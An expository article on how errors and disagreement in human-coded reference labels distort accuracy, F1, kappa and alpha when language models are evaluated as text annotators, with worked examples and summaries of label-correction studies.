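# How errors in human-coded reference labels limit what can be measured about language models as annotators

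## Human labels, codebooks and agreement scores

Text annotation, also called coding, means sorting texts into categories by following written rules. Social scientists use it to turn newspapers, speeches and social media posts into data they can count. People did this by hand for most of the field's history, but researchers now give much of the work to large language models, which take the rules as a prompt and return a label for each text. Researchers usually judge such a model by how often its labels match the ones people gave to the same texts. Because the human labels also contain mistakes and disagreements, researchers cannot separate the model's errors from the people's using a match score alone.

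### How people produce the labels

Even a simple task like labeling news posts as political or not political includes hard cases, such as a post about a senator's wedding or a city's dispute over who pays for a stadium. Researchers therefore write a codebook, a set of instructions that defines each label and states when to apply it. A codebook for this task might define a political post as one about government, elections or public policy, include the stadium post because public money is at stake, and exclude the wedding post. People called coders apply the codebook, and their final labels become the reference labels against which researchers later score a model. Many papers call these gold labels or ground truth.

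Researchers often leave a concept undefined when they use a model to measure it. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight flagship social science journals and found 50 tasks in which researchers had used a model to measure a social concept. In 29 of them, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without trying to define it.

Agreement scores also depend on how the coders work. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, list three conditions: coders share the same instructions, they work independently, and the texts they label in common are a random or nearly random sample of the whole collection. If coders discuss the cases, their agreement reflects the discussion as much as the codebook. Krippendorff has also published stricter requirements, which Artstein and Poesio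 (2008) summarise in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. A team needs at least three coders, stated criteria for choosing them, and instructions fixed before coding starts. Many projects don't meet these requirements because teams add rules as odd cases appear, or use long-term collaborators as coders, who may agree because they know what the study is for.

When several coders label the same text, their labels have to be combined into one. A common method is to use the majority label, the one that more than half of the coders chose. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful social media posts about US elections, treated the majority vote of its human coders as ground truth and scored language models against it. In other projects, one person labels nearly everything and a second person labels a small subset so that the team can estimate how reliable the rest is.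 Artstein and Poesio describe this arrangement as typical in computational linguistics.

### Scoring a model against the labels

Suppose coders label 1,000 posts and mark 200 as political. A model labels the same posts using the same codebook and marks 220 as political.

| | Coders: political | Coders: not political |
|---|---|---|
| Model: political | 150 | 70 |
| Model: not political | 50 | 730 |

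Accuracy is the share of all posts on which the model matches the reference, here 880 out of 1,000, or 0.88. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are political according to the reference: 150 of 220, or 0.68. Recall is the share of the reference's political posts that the model found: 150 of 200, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

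which comes to 0.71. A harmonic mean lies nearer to the smaller of its two numbers, so very good recall cannot make up for very bad precision.

Accuracy overstates a model's performance when one answer is much more common than the other. A program that answered "not political" to every post would have an accuracy of 0.80 on these data without finding any political posts. F1 ignores the 730 posts that neither the model nor the coders marked as political, so researchers report it when they care about the less common label. All four scores are based on matches with the coders' labels, so a model's correct answer counts as an error when the coders were wrong.

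### Agreement beyond chance

Before relying on reference labels, researchers check how far coders who label the same texts independently agree, which is called inter-coder reliability. The crudest measure is raw agreement, the share of texts on which two coders gave the same label. Artstein and Poesio work through an example in which two coders sort 100 utterances into two types. With their counts moved over to news posts, it looks like this:

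| | Coder A: political | Coder A: not political | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder B: political | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Coder B: not political | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The coders agree on 20 + 50 = 70 posts, so raw agreement is 0.70. But some of that would have happened if neither had read anything. Coder A marks 30% of posts political and coder B marks 40%. If their labels had no connection to the posts, both would mark the same post political 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 of the time, and both would leave it unmarked 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 of the time. Expected agreement is therefore 0.54. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders actually reached:

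kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35.

Seventy per cent sounds respectable. There were 46 points to win above chance, though, and the coders won 16 of them.

Researchers also calculate the same score between a person and a model. For *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), which concerns reporting on the Russo-Ukrainian war, two people judged whether each of 150 sentences took a stance for or against someone or something, or took no stance. They agreed on 86%, with a kappa of 0.77. One of them agreed with the language model phi-4 on 73%, with a kappa of 0.62.

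Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two coders, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Their 20 labels include 14 zeros and 6 ones. Two labels drawn at random from that pool would differ 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 44.2% of the time, while Meg and Owen differ 40% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442 = 0.095, which means they agree only slightly more often than randomly drawn labels would.

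Alpha and kappa estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa uses each coder's own rate of saying "political", while alpha pools everybody's labels. The difference is small on the table of 100 posts, where alpha is 0.34 and kappa is 0.35. Alpha also works with any number of coders, with missing labels and with ordered scales. Hayes and Krippendorff had five coders rate how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-point scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Alpha was 0.76 when ratings close together counted as a smaller disagreement than ratings far apart, and 0.48 when all mismatches counted equally, so an alpha on an ordered scale means little unless the paper states which version it used.

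Researchers disagree about which agreement score to use. Hayes and Krippendorff consider kappa unsuitable for judging reliability because, at a given level of raw agreement, it rises as the two coders differ more in how often they use each label. Artstein and Poesio think this objection is overstated and note that the difference between the scores is usually small in practice. They still recommend alpha, or a closely related score, for showing that other coders could reproduce the labels.

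Researchers customarily treat labels with an alpha of 0.8 or more as reliable, draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard anything lower. The rule comes from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, and Jean Carletta brought it into computational linguistics in 1996. Its basis is weak. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 to a comment that correlations between two hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is lower, which applies to only one use of the data. Their own simulations show that labels with an alpha above 0.8 can still mislead if the coders' disagreements follow a pattern. Krippendorff offered the lower threshold very cautiously, according to Artstein and Poesio, and later described even 0.8 as "a pretty low standard". Many medical researchers accept values above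 0.4. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art", and the later literature on language models has not given it a firmer basis.

### Rare labels

Chance-corrected scores fall sharply when one label is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 10 out of 100 posts as political, but both mark only 4 of the same posts. They agree on 88 posts, the 4 that both marked and the 84 that neither did. Expected agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. If each coder had marked 50 posts and they still agreed on 88, expected agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.76. Artstein and Poesio describe an extreme case in which 95% of items belong to one category. Coders who label at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, so a raw agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

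Raw agreement can also be high while alpha is low in real coding when positive labels are rare. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) did their own coding of texts from 14 published political science studies. In four of these, fewer than 14% of labels were positive, raw agreement exceeded 85%, and alpha was below 0.45. For one of the four, which concerned whether a text raised commercial issues, raw agreement was 90% and alpha was 0.37. For fiscal policy, a more common label, raw agreement was 88% and alpha was 0.73.

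Artstein and Poesio convincingly defend these low scores, which some writers treat as a paradox or a defect. Reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and coders who marked everything "not political" without reading would agree perfectly and mostly be right without showing that ability. When a label is rare, kappa is roughly the share of one coder's rare labels that the other coder also gave, less a small correction. In the example, that share is 4 out of 10. A researcher interested in political posts needs this number, but a low kappa does not mean that most of the labels are wrong, since nearly all the "not political" ones may be correct.

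The scores are also unstable in small samples. In the same example, if one coder changes a single label so that both mark that post, kappa rises from 0.33 to 0.41. Nakamura and colleagues give the same warning about their samples of 100 texts.

### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable if different coders using the same codebook produce the same ones, and valid if they capture the concept the researcher had in mind. Unreliable labels are unlikely to be valid. Artstein and Poesio point out that if coders are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the coding scheme does not suit the data. But agreement does not guarantee validity, since coders can share a prejudice and make the same mistake.

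If a codebook counted a post as political whenever it contained a politician's name, coders would agree almost perfectly, but they would include a post about a senator's wedding and miss one about a rent strike that named nobody. Nakamura and colleagues see a standing tension here. Mechanical rules are easy to apply consistently but tend to miss the intended concept, while more holistic judgement stays closer to the concept but depends more on the individual reader.

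Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, argue that a model is like a trained coder following a codebook and should meet the same reliability standards. This is sensible, but repeated runs of one model are not independent coders. Hayes and Krippendorff distinguish stability from reproducibility, which requires different observers to arrive at the same data, and a model that repeats the same mistake on every run is perfectly stable. The finding in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (2023) that GPT-4 had a much higher alpha than human coders is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

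Comparing a model's labels with human labels tests convergent validity, the degree to which two measurements of the same concept agree. Errors in the human labels limit what the comparison can show about the model.

### Validation after 2023

Researchers were checking automated methods against hand coding long before language models. The older tools, such as word lists and simple classifiers, were plainly cruder than a human reader, so it was reasonable to attribute every mismatch to the algorithm. Researchers kept doing so in 2023, when a wave of papers compared ChatGPT with crowd workers and experts. The models in those papers are now several generations old. The GPT-4 study of Twitter messages could check answers against the record, because its task was to guess whether a tweet's author was a Democrat or a Republican. Most projects have no such record to check against, for example when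 they code whether a news post is political.

*Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching, 2023) recommends a procedure for checking a model's labels against human ones. The researcher writes a codebook and gives it to the model and to at least two subject-matter experts. They all label the same random sample of 250 to 1,250 texts, or considerably more if the label is very rare. The researcher calculates accuracy, precision, recall and F1 on part of the sample and revises the codebook where the model went wrong. The researcher then tests the model on texts that weren't used in the revision and uses the results to decide whether the model is suitable for the task.

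In one study, GPT-4 annotated 27 tasks from 11 datasets, with a median accuracy of 0.850 and a median F1 of 0.707. On nine tasks, either precision or recall fell below 0.5. Within a single dataset of political speeches, F1 ranged from 0.259 on one task to 0.811 on another. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but the study's reason for testing each task separately does not depend on the model. A good result on one task is little evidence of a good result on the next.

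*Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024), a follow-up study, used a fixed design of 250 texts for revising the prompt and 1,000 for the final test. Research assistants had produced the human labels for 41% of the tasks, experts for 37% and crowd workers for 22%. Pangakis and Wolken treated all of these labels as ground truth because the original procedures had passed peer review at high-impact journals. But peer review of a procedure is weak evidence that any individual label is correct. The 2023 paper acknowledges that when a model scores badly against human labels, the people, the model or both may have made the mistakes.

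Practice since then has been uneven. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) includes a review of 93 papers on using models as coders, a large fraction of which recommend it without rigorous validation. Guides such as *Generative Large Language Models (gLLMs) in Content Analysis* (2025) now present validity and reliability checks as best practice. In the flagship journals that Desai and colleagues searched, researchers compared the model with a measurement presumed to be better in 39 of the 50 tasks, and in 30 of those the measurement came from people. For 8 tasks they reported no validation. One human reference sample contained 50 of 68,000 posts. In six tasks, researchers checked a model against human labels without reporting how much the coders agreed with each other.

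## How errors in the reference labels change a model's score

A model matches a reference label when it and the coder are both right or both give the same wrong label. Anyone who knows roughly how often the coder is wrong can work out how those errors change the score.

### From true accuracy to measured accuracy

Suppose a codebook has K labels. Let e be the reference error rate, the share of texts the coder gets wrong, and let T be the model's true accuracy, the share it gets right. Assume for now that the model's mistakes have no connection with the coder's. Both are then right on T × (1 − e) of the texts and both are wrong on (1 − T) × e of them. Two wrong answers match only if they are the same wrong answer. If the coder picks each of the K − 1 wrong labels equally often, that happens once in K − 1 times, so

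measured accuracy = T × (1 − e) + (1 − T) × e / (K − 1).

Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, a paper on labelling management texts with language models, collect the terms in T and add one for mistakes that are connected:

measured accuracy = a × T + b + J,

where a = 1 − e − e / (K − 1) and b = e / (K − 1).

The constant b is the score a model would get if it were always wrong, since it would sometimes repeat the coder's mistakes. The slope a is how much the score rises for each point of true accuracy. J is the contribution of shared errors. It is zero if the model and the coder err independently, and positive if they give the same label more often than independent errors would produce.

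With two labels, a is 1 − 2e and b is e. If the coder is wrong on 15% of texts and J is zero, measured accuracy is 0.7 × T + 0.15.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 85% |
| 95% | 81.5% |
| 85% | 74.5% |
| 50% | 50% |

Label errors lower a perfect model's score by 15 points but don't lower the score of a model that guesses by coin flip. They also shrink the gap between the 95% model and the 85% model from 10 points to 7. The smaller gap is harder to detect, so a researcher who scores both models on the same texts needs about twice as many texts to be equally sure that one is better.

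Using more labels helps a little, because the model and the coder are less likely to choose the same wrong label. Cheng and colleagues sort business proposals using six labels. With that many, the same coder gives a slope of 0.82, and the 10-point gap shrinks to 8.2 points. The perfect model still scores 85%, because it matches the coder only where the coder is right.

The formula assumes that coders are equally likely to err whatever the true label is, and equally likely to pick each wrong label when they do. It also assumes that they label the texts without seeing the model's answers, because otherwise they may adopt its mistakes. A researcher can guarantee the second assumption but not the first. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) trace variation in human labels to ambiguous items, differing interpretations and simple mistakes. Of these, only simple mistakes are likely to be spread evenly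 across the labels. For example, a coder who thinks a city's dispute over stadium funding is not politics will mark every such post "not political" and will rarely make the opposite mistake.

J can be nonzero even when the coder and the model work separately. Cheng and colleagues point out that both can make the same error on a text because it is ambiguous or the codebook is unclear.

### Human agreement is not the ceiling

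If two coders each label 85% of texts correctly and err independently, and there are only two possible labels, they agree on 74.5% of texts. Both are right on 72.25% (0.85 × 0.85) and both are wrong on 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15). A perfect model agrees with either coder on 85% of texts, more than the coders agree with each other, because only one side of the comparison contains errors. Any model that is more than 85% accurate will also match a coder more often than the other coder does, as long as its errors are independent too.

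The same holds for chance-corrected scores. If half the texts are positive, the two coders have a kappa of 0.49 with each other, and the perfect model has a kappa of 0.70 with either of them, which is the square root of 0.49. Correlations follow a similar rule. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) gives the highest correlation a model can reach as the square root of the reference's reliability. For fluency in second-language speech, the reference was the consensus of 80 raters, with a reliability of 0.979, so a perfect model could reach 0.99. A single trained rater reached only 0.62, well below that limit.

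Researchers have often described agreement between people as an upper bound on machine performance. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen collected six papers that make this claim, none of which cited a source for it. They also asked a professional literature search service to find where the idea came from, but neither they nor the service found a source. The search did find six other papers, reporting on 20 systems that had scored above human agreement. The median F1 of those systems was 0.84, against a median human agreement of 0.75.

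These counterexamples show that this happens, but not how often, because the service was looking for them. Some of the comparisons also favor the model. In one, on detecting deception in trial recordings, the human annotators' kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20. F1 isn't corrected for chance, so a model's F1 exceeding a kappa that low means little.

The six statements do not all make the same claim. Resnik and Lin wrote that human agreement limits "our ability to measure automated performance". That is defensible, because noisy labels make differences between models harder to detect. Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim applied the limit to "the accuracy of any classifier", which the arithmetic above contradicts.

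The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) is that human agreement approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. The classifier came close to the level of agreement between coders on three of the paper's datasets, but a gap remained on three others. The close results are consistent with an upper bound, but a classifier about as accurate as one coder would also score near human agreement even if no such bound existed.

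Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a simulation to test whether agreement between coders limits a model's score. They simulated two coders whose probability of calling an item positive depended on a single number attached to the item. Each coder labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model trained on the 1,000 labels had an average F1 of 0.67 against the coders, while the coders had 0.58 against each other. The model scored higher because it had learned the tendency both coders followed and applied it every time, whereas each coder's labels also varied by chance.

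A more realistic version of the simulation gave the coders different thresholds, made them more consistent, added random noise to the model's answers, and let the coders use a second number that the model did not have. The model beat human agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations of settings. In seven of the eight failures the model's answers were noisy, and in six the model was missing the most information.

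Richie and colleagues think the belief that agreement between people limits a model's score survived partly because older language software usually did miss much of the information a reader uses. Another reason is that models do tend to perform better where people agree more. Boguslav and Cohen found a rank correlation of 0.51 between the two across all the systems they examined. Because agreement predicts a model's score fairly well, people can easily mistake it for a limit on that score.

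*Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) still describes human labels as "a clear upper bound on achievable performance", although its combined human ranking has an alpha of 1.0 by construction. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) argues instead that human labels can no longer be an unquestioned gold standard now that models may match or exceed human reliability.

A model that scores above human agreement is not necessarily better than people at the task. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a paper on the quality of scientific figures, a model came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two people came within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. An average of several ratings has less noise than one person's rating, so it was easier for the model to match.

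In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a model judge scored the same 168 images. The judge's kappa with the majority of the four people was 0.73, while the average kappa between two people was 0.53. A fairer comparison also measures each person against a group. Each person's scores had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.66 with the mean of the other three, and the judge's had a correlation of 0.70 with the mean of all four, so the judge still leads, but by much less.

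*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses a stricter procedure to estimate the ceiling, or best possible score. It divides the coders of each text into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one group's labels and tests the model against the other's. If a model beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the paper treats the result as a reason to suspect a ceiling set too low, leaked test labels or a mismatch in procedure, rather than as grounds to announce superhuman performance.

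### Shared errors can lift a score above the limit

The 85% limit in the two-label example holds only if J is zero or negative. Suppose a coder and a model each label the same 1,000 posts and get 150 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, about 22 fall on the same posts and the model scores 74.5%. If instead 100 fall on the same posts, the two disagree on the 50 posts where only the model erred and the 50 where only the coder did. The model's measured accuracy is then 90% and J is 15.5 points. The model scores five points higher than a perfect model would, although its true accuracy is still 85%.

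In the extreme, a model that reproduced every one of the coder's mistakes would score 100%.

When there are two possible labels, J is twice the difference between the share of texts that the model and the reference labels both get wrong and the share expected if their errors were independent. Here, J is 2 × (0.10 − 0.0225) = 0.155. A researcher cannot observe the share that both get wrong, since a shared mistake looks the same as a correct match.

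Without any assumption about where the errors fall, the score shows only that true accuracy lies within e of measured accuracy. If the coder is wrong on 15% of texts and the model scores 85%, its true accuracy may be anything from 70% to 100%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on true accuracy. The formula gives the same result for two labels when J is zero and the model is right more than half the time. The bound can fail when the model shares the coder's mistakes, as with the model that scored 90% when its true accuracy was 85%.

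Shared errors also complicate comparisons between models. If two models face the same reference labels, b cancels out:

difference in measured accuracy = a × (difference in true accuracy) + (difference in J).

A measured improvement is therefore real only if it is larger than the increase in J. Cheng and colleagues expect J to change little when only the prompt or the model changes, and they think a better model will probably share fewer of the mistakes in the reference labels. These expectations are reasonable when the two models are alike, but less safe when one of them learned from labels made by the people who coded the reference, or by people with the same habits.

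They also tried to measure J. They treated the labels on which three trained coders agreed unanimously as the truth, and used the model's match rate on those texts as its true accuracy. For the best model on each task, J was at most 0.01 in absolute value on four of six tasks and somewhat larger on the other two, where a text could have several labels at once.

This is less reassuring than it seems. Texts on which three people agree are usually the easy ones, so a model's accuracy on them is probably higher than its accuracy overall, and an inflated T makes J look smaller. A mistake that all three coders made would not show up. Cheng and colleagues found one task, sorting customer-service remarks by intent, where most models agreed better with less-trained coders than with trained ones, and they read this as a sign of shared errors.

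### F1 when the label is rare

Accuracy hides most of the damage when one label is rare, and F1 exaggerates it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are positive. The coder misses 5 of them and wrongly marks 30 others, so 35 labels are wrong, an error rate of 3.5%. A perfect model gives this table:

| | Coder: positive | Coder: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model: positive | 45 | 5 |
| Perfect model: negative | 30 | 920 |

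The model's measured accuracy is 96.5%. Its precision is 45 out of 50, or 0.90. Its recall is 45 out of 75, or 0.60, because the reference labels wrongly count 30 negative posts as positive. Its F1 is 0.72. Pangakis and colleagues found a median F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4, and a score like that could come from a mediocre model with good labels or from a very good model with labels like these.

A worse model can again score higher than a perfect one. Suppose a second model finds the same 45 positive posts as the coder, misses the same 5, and wrongly marks as positive 15 of the coder's 30 false positives. All 60 posts it marks are positive in the reference, so its precision is 1.00, its recall is 60 out of 75 (0.80), and its F1 is 0.89. Its F1 against the truth would be 0.82, but a researcher comparing the two models by F1 against the reference would choose it over the perfect model.

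How much coder errors lower a model's F1 depends on how rare the label is as well as on how careful the coder is. The coder in the earlier example is wrong on 15% of texts, whatever the true label. If half of the 1,000 posts are positive, a perfect model scored against this coder's labels has an F1 of 0.85. If 50 are positive, the coder finds about 42 of them and wrongly marks about 142 others as positive. The perfect model's F1 then falls to 0.36, although its accuracy is 85% in both cases.

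### What happened when researchers corrected the labels

Several groups have looked for wrong labels in existing datasets, corrected them and scored the models again. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used four datasets in which people had judged whether one text is factually consistent with another. The researchers sampled 160 examples from each dataset and had four language models label them. Where the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers rechecked the example without seeing either label, then discussed any disagreement.

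| Dataset | Task | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

These percentages amount to 84 wrong labels out of 640, or 13%. The models had disagreed with 182 labels, so a little under half of their apparent mistakes came from errors in the dataset's labels.

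Nahum and colleagues then scored nine models against both sets of labels, so the formula can be checked against their results. If e is 13% and J is zero, a model's accuracy on the original labels should be about 0.74 times its accuracy on the corrected labels, plus 0.13.

| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels | Original accuracy predicted with J = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
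| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| PaLM2 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| NLI model | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The prediction is within two points for the three large language models but 9 or 10 points too low for the two smaller models at the bottom. Those two matched the original labels far more often than they would have if their errors were independent of the errors in the labels. This is probably because Nahum and colleagues had fine-tuned both on other examples from the same four datasets, wrong labels included, so the models could learn the datasets' recurring mistakes and score higher by repeating them in the test. When the labels changed, DeBERTa-v3 fell from second to eighth in a ranking of how well each model separated consistent from inconsistent texts.

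The language models' gains should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers rechecked only the examples on which the models disagreed with the label. There were two possible answers, so every correction turned one of the models' combined answers from wrong to right. The combined score could therefore only rise, and it went from 72% to 85%. Nobody rechecked the other 458 examples, where the models may have repeated mistakes in the original labels. Selection doesn't explain all of the gains, since GPT-4o gained nine points without being among the four models used to choose the examples. However, GPT-4o probably makes much the same errors as GPT-4. The corrected labels are also uncertain, since the two experts had a kappa of only 0.49 before they discussed their differences.

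Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, made a similar correction with more safeguards. The task is to choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. Models flagged 363 of 4,917 items as suspicious, and three professional lexicographers reviewed them independently, without seeing the original labels or the models' choices. A label changed only if at least two of the three agreed on a new one. For example, "week" in "the past week" was originally labeled as a seven-day period starting on a Sunday, and all three lexicographers chose the sense that covers any seven days.

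The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. On the corrected set the best model scored 95.6%, so it was wrong on about 214 of the remaining 4,861 items. When models are this accurate, the errors in the labels are about as numerous as the best model's errors, and small differences between leading models on the old labels meant very little. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that every change moved a label towards a reading that at least one strong model had preferred, and that this selection favours language models as a class.

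Correcting the labels without starting from the tested models' answers avoids this. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), people corrected examples in datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas, without access to the outputs of the models under evaluation.

Correcting labels can also turn a model's successes into errors, which a check limited to its apparent mistakes will miss. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports the same problem in image recognition. On one set of images, a model's accuracy went from 64.3% to 65.3% after correction, a change within the margin of error. But 26% of the model's original errors had become correct, and 13% of its original successes had become errors because the old label named something that was not in the picture. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the one-point change alone would have suggested that the labels were fine.

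The ranking of models on that benchmark changed less than their accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the old order and the new. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports a larger change in ranking for systems that turn questions into database queries. On a random subset of a text-to-SQL benchmark, the systems' ranking with the original labels closely followed the public leaderboard but correlated only weakly with their ranking with the corrected labels.

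Under the formula, label errors can preserve or change the order of the models. Random errors shrink the gaps between models' scores but don't change their expected order. The order changes when some models share more of the labels' mistakes than others do, or when the models' scores are so close that a few dozen labels determine which is higher.

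## Why one coder's labels cannot show whether a model is good enough

Suppose a model labels a post about a city's stadium funding as political, and the coder labels it as not political. The model may be wrong, the coder may be wrong because of haste or a misreading of the codebook, or the codebook may not settle the case, so that a careful person could defend either label. Comparing a model's labels with human labels shows whether the model reproduces them, as Nakamura and colleagues point out, but it cannot show which of these three explanations is correct. If the model and the coder differ on 200 of 1,000 posts, the researcher does not know how many of those differences each explanation accounts for.

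Rereading the mismatches helps, but it adds another round of human judgement. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) had models mark passages in texts, such as those that use a propaganda technique. Researchers judged the models' annotations on 216 texts without seeing who or what had produced them. The annotations they judged correct overlapped with the human annotations by only 24%, measured in characters, or 51% on a looser measure. A score against the human annotations would have counted much of that correct work as error. The researchers also judged 108 of the human annotations and rated 45.3% of them correct, about the same as for the models. These ratings are human labels too, and the scale included "undecidable" for cases the researchers could not settle.

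The reference error rate e has no clear meaning for any text without a single right label. *Whose truth is it anyway* questions the usual assumption that each text has one correct reading, and with it the belief that agreement among coders guarantees a valid one. Suppose a model and a coder label every clear post correctly, and each independently picks at random between the same two defensible labels on ambiguous posts. If 20% of the posts are ambiguous, the two will match on about 90% of all posts, although neither has made an error.

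### What a score of 80% can mean

Even if every text had exactly one right label, a researcher with one coder could not work out how accurate the model is. With two labels and unrelated errors, the formula from Cheng and colleagues gives measured accuracy as T × (1 − 2e) + e, so the true accuracy is

T = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e).

To calculate the model's true accuracy, T, from its measured accuracy, the researcher also needs the coder's error rate, e. One set of labels contains no information about e.

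| Coder's error rate (e) | True accuracy of a model that scores 80% | Score of a model that is truly 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 90% |
| 5% | 83.3% | 86% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 82% |
| 15% | 92.9% | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 74% |

A model that agrees with one coder's labels on 80% of texts may be wrong on one text in five, or it may be perfect and the coder wrong on one text in five. Statisticians call the model's true accuracy "not identified", meaning that several values of it fit the data equally well, however many texts the researcher collects.

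Suppose the researcher decides that a model is good enough if it labels at least 90% of texts correctly. A model that scores 80% meets this standard if the coder is wrong on at least 12.5% of texts and fails otherwise, but the researcher cannot tell which is true. Requiring a score of 90% does not work either, because the score of a model that just meets the standard depends on the coder, as the right-hand column shows. Against a coder who is wrong on 10% of texts, only a perfect model would be expected to score 90%. Against a worse coder, no model would be expected to, unless it made the same mistakes as the coder. A lower cut-off can pass a worse model and fail a better one. If the cut-off is 80%, a model that is right on 80% of texts passes with a flawless coder, while a model that is right on 92% scores 79.4% and fails with a coder who is wrong on 15%.

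Shared errors would widen the range further, because the true accuracy could then lie anywhere within e of the score.

Many coders also make one kind of mistake more often than the other, which adds another unknown. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) covers the case in which a person reviews a model's answers and marks each one right or wrong. Let s be the share of right answers that the reviewer accepts and α the share of wrong answers that the reviewer accepts. The model's true accuracy is then

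T = (observed score − α) / (s − α).

Suppose one reviewer marks 82% of a model's answers right. If the reviewer accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the model's true accuracy is 80%. If the reviewer accepts only 85% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, its true accuracy is about 96%. A lenient reviewer can raise a model's score above its true accuracy and a strict one can lower it, so the researcher cannot assume that human error makes models look worse than they are.

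For *In Validations We Trust?* (2020), Song and colleagues used large Monte Carlo simulations to study how often errors in human labels lead researchers to misjudge an automated method. They generated many artificial datasets with known correct labels, then compared the conclusion a researcher would draw from imperfect human labels with the correct one. Researchers were substantially more likely to misjudge the method when nobody had ensured the quality of the human labels.

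Suppose a model is right on 88% of texts, the standard is 85%, and a researcher tests the model against one coder's labels on 500 texts. If the coder is wrong on 2% of texts, the model will score below 85% in about one sample in six. If the coder is wrong on 10%, the model's expected score is 80.4%, and it will score below 85% in more than 99 samples out of 100.

Even experts sometimes produce labels this unreliable. Hardy's *All that Glitters* analyzed human and model ratings of classroom teaching quality, for which expert raters had very low reliability. The standard metrics could hide both how bad the labels were and how good the models were.

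### More texts from the same coder

The usual remedy for an uncertain score is a larger test set, which reduces sampling error but does not make the model's accuracy any clearer. With 100 texts, a score of 80% has a margin of sampling error of about 8 points either way. With 1,000 texts the margin is about 2.5 points, and with 10,000 it is under 1 point. But even if the coder labels 10,000 texts, the true accuracy may be anything from 80% to 100%, because e is still unknown.

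The narrower margin can also mislead readers. If a paper reports an accuracy of 80%, plus or minus 2.5 points, the result rules out a score of 93% against that coder's labels, but readers may wrongly conclude that it also rules out a true accuracy of 93%.

Asking the same coder to label some texts again is more informative. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) used one person's labels as the reference for sorting images by visibility. In August 2025 that person relabelled 232 images from May and changed 54% of the exact labels. Most changes were small. Among the 161 images given a visibility class both times, the two labels were at most one class apart for 94%, and on the same side of a coarser split between good and poor for 89%. If each image has one right label, every changed label means at least one of the two was wrong, so the person's average error rate across the two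 rounds was at least 27%. The paper reasonably recommends reporting the coarser scores alongside exact accuracy.

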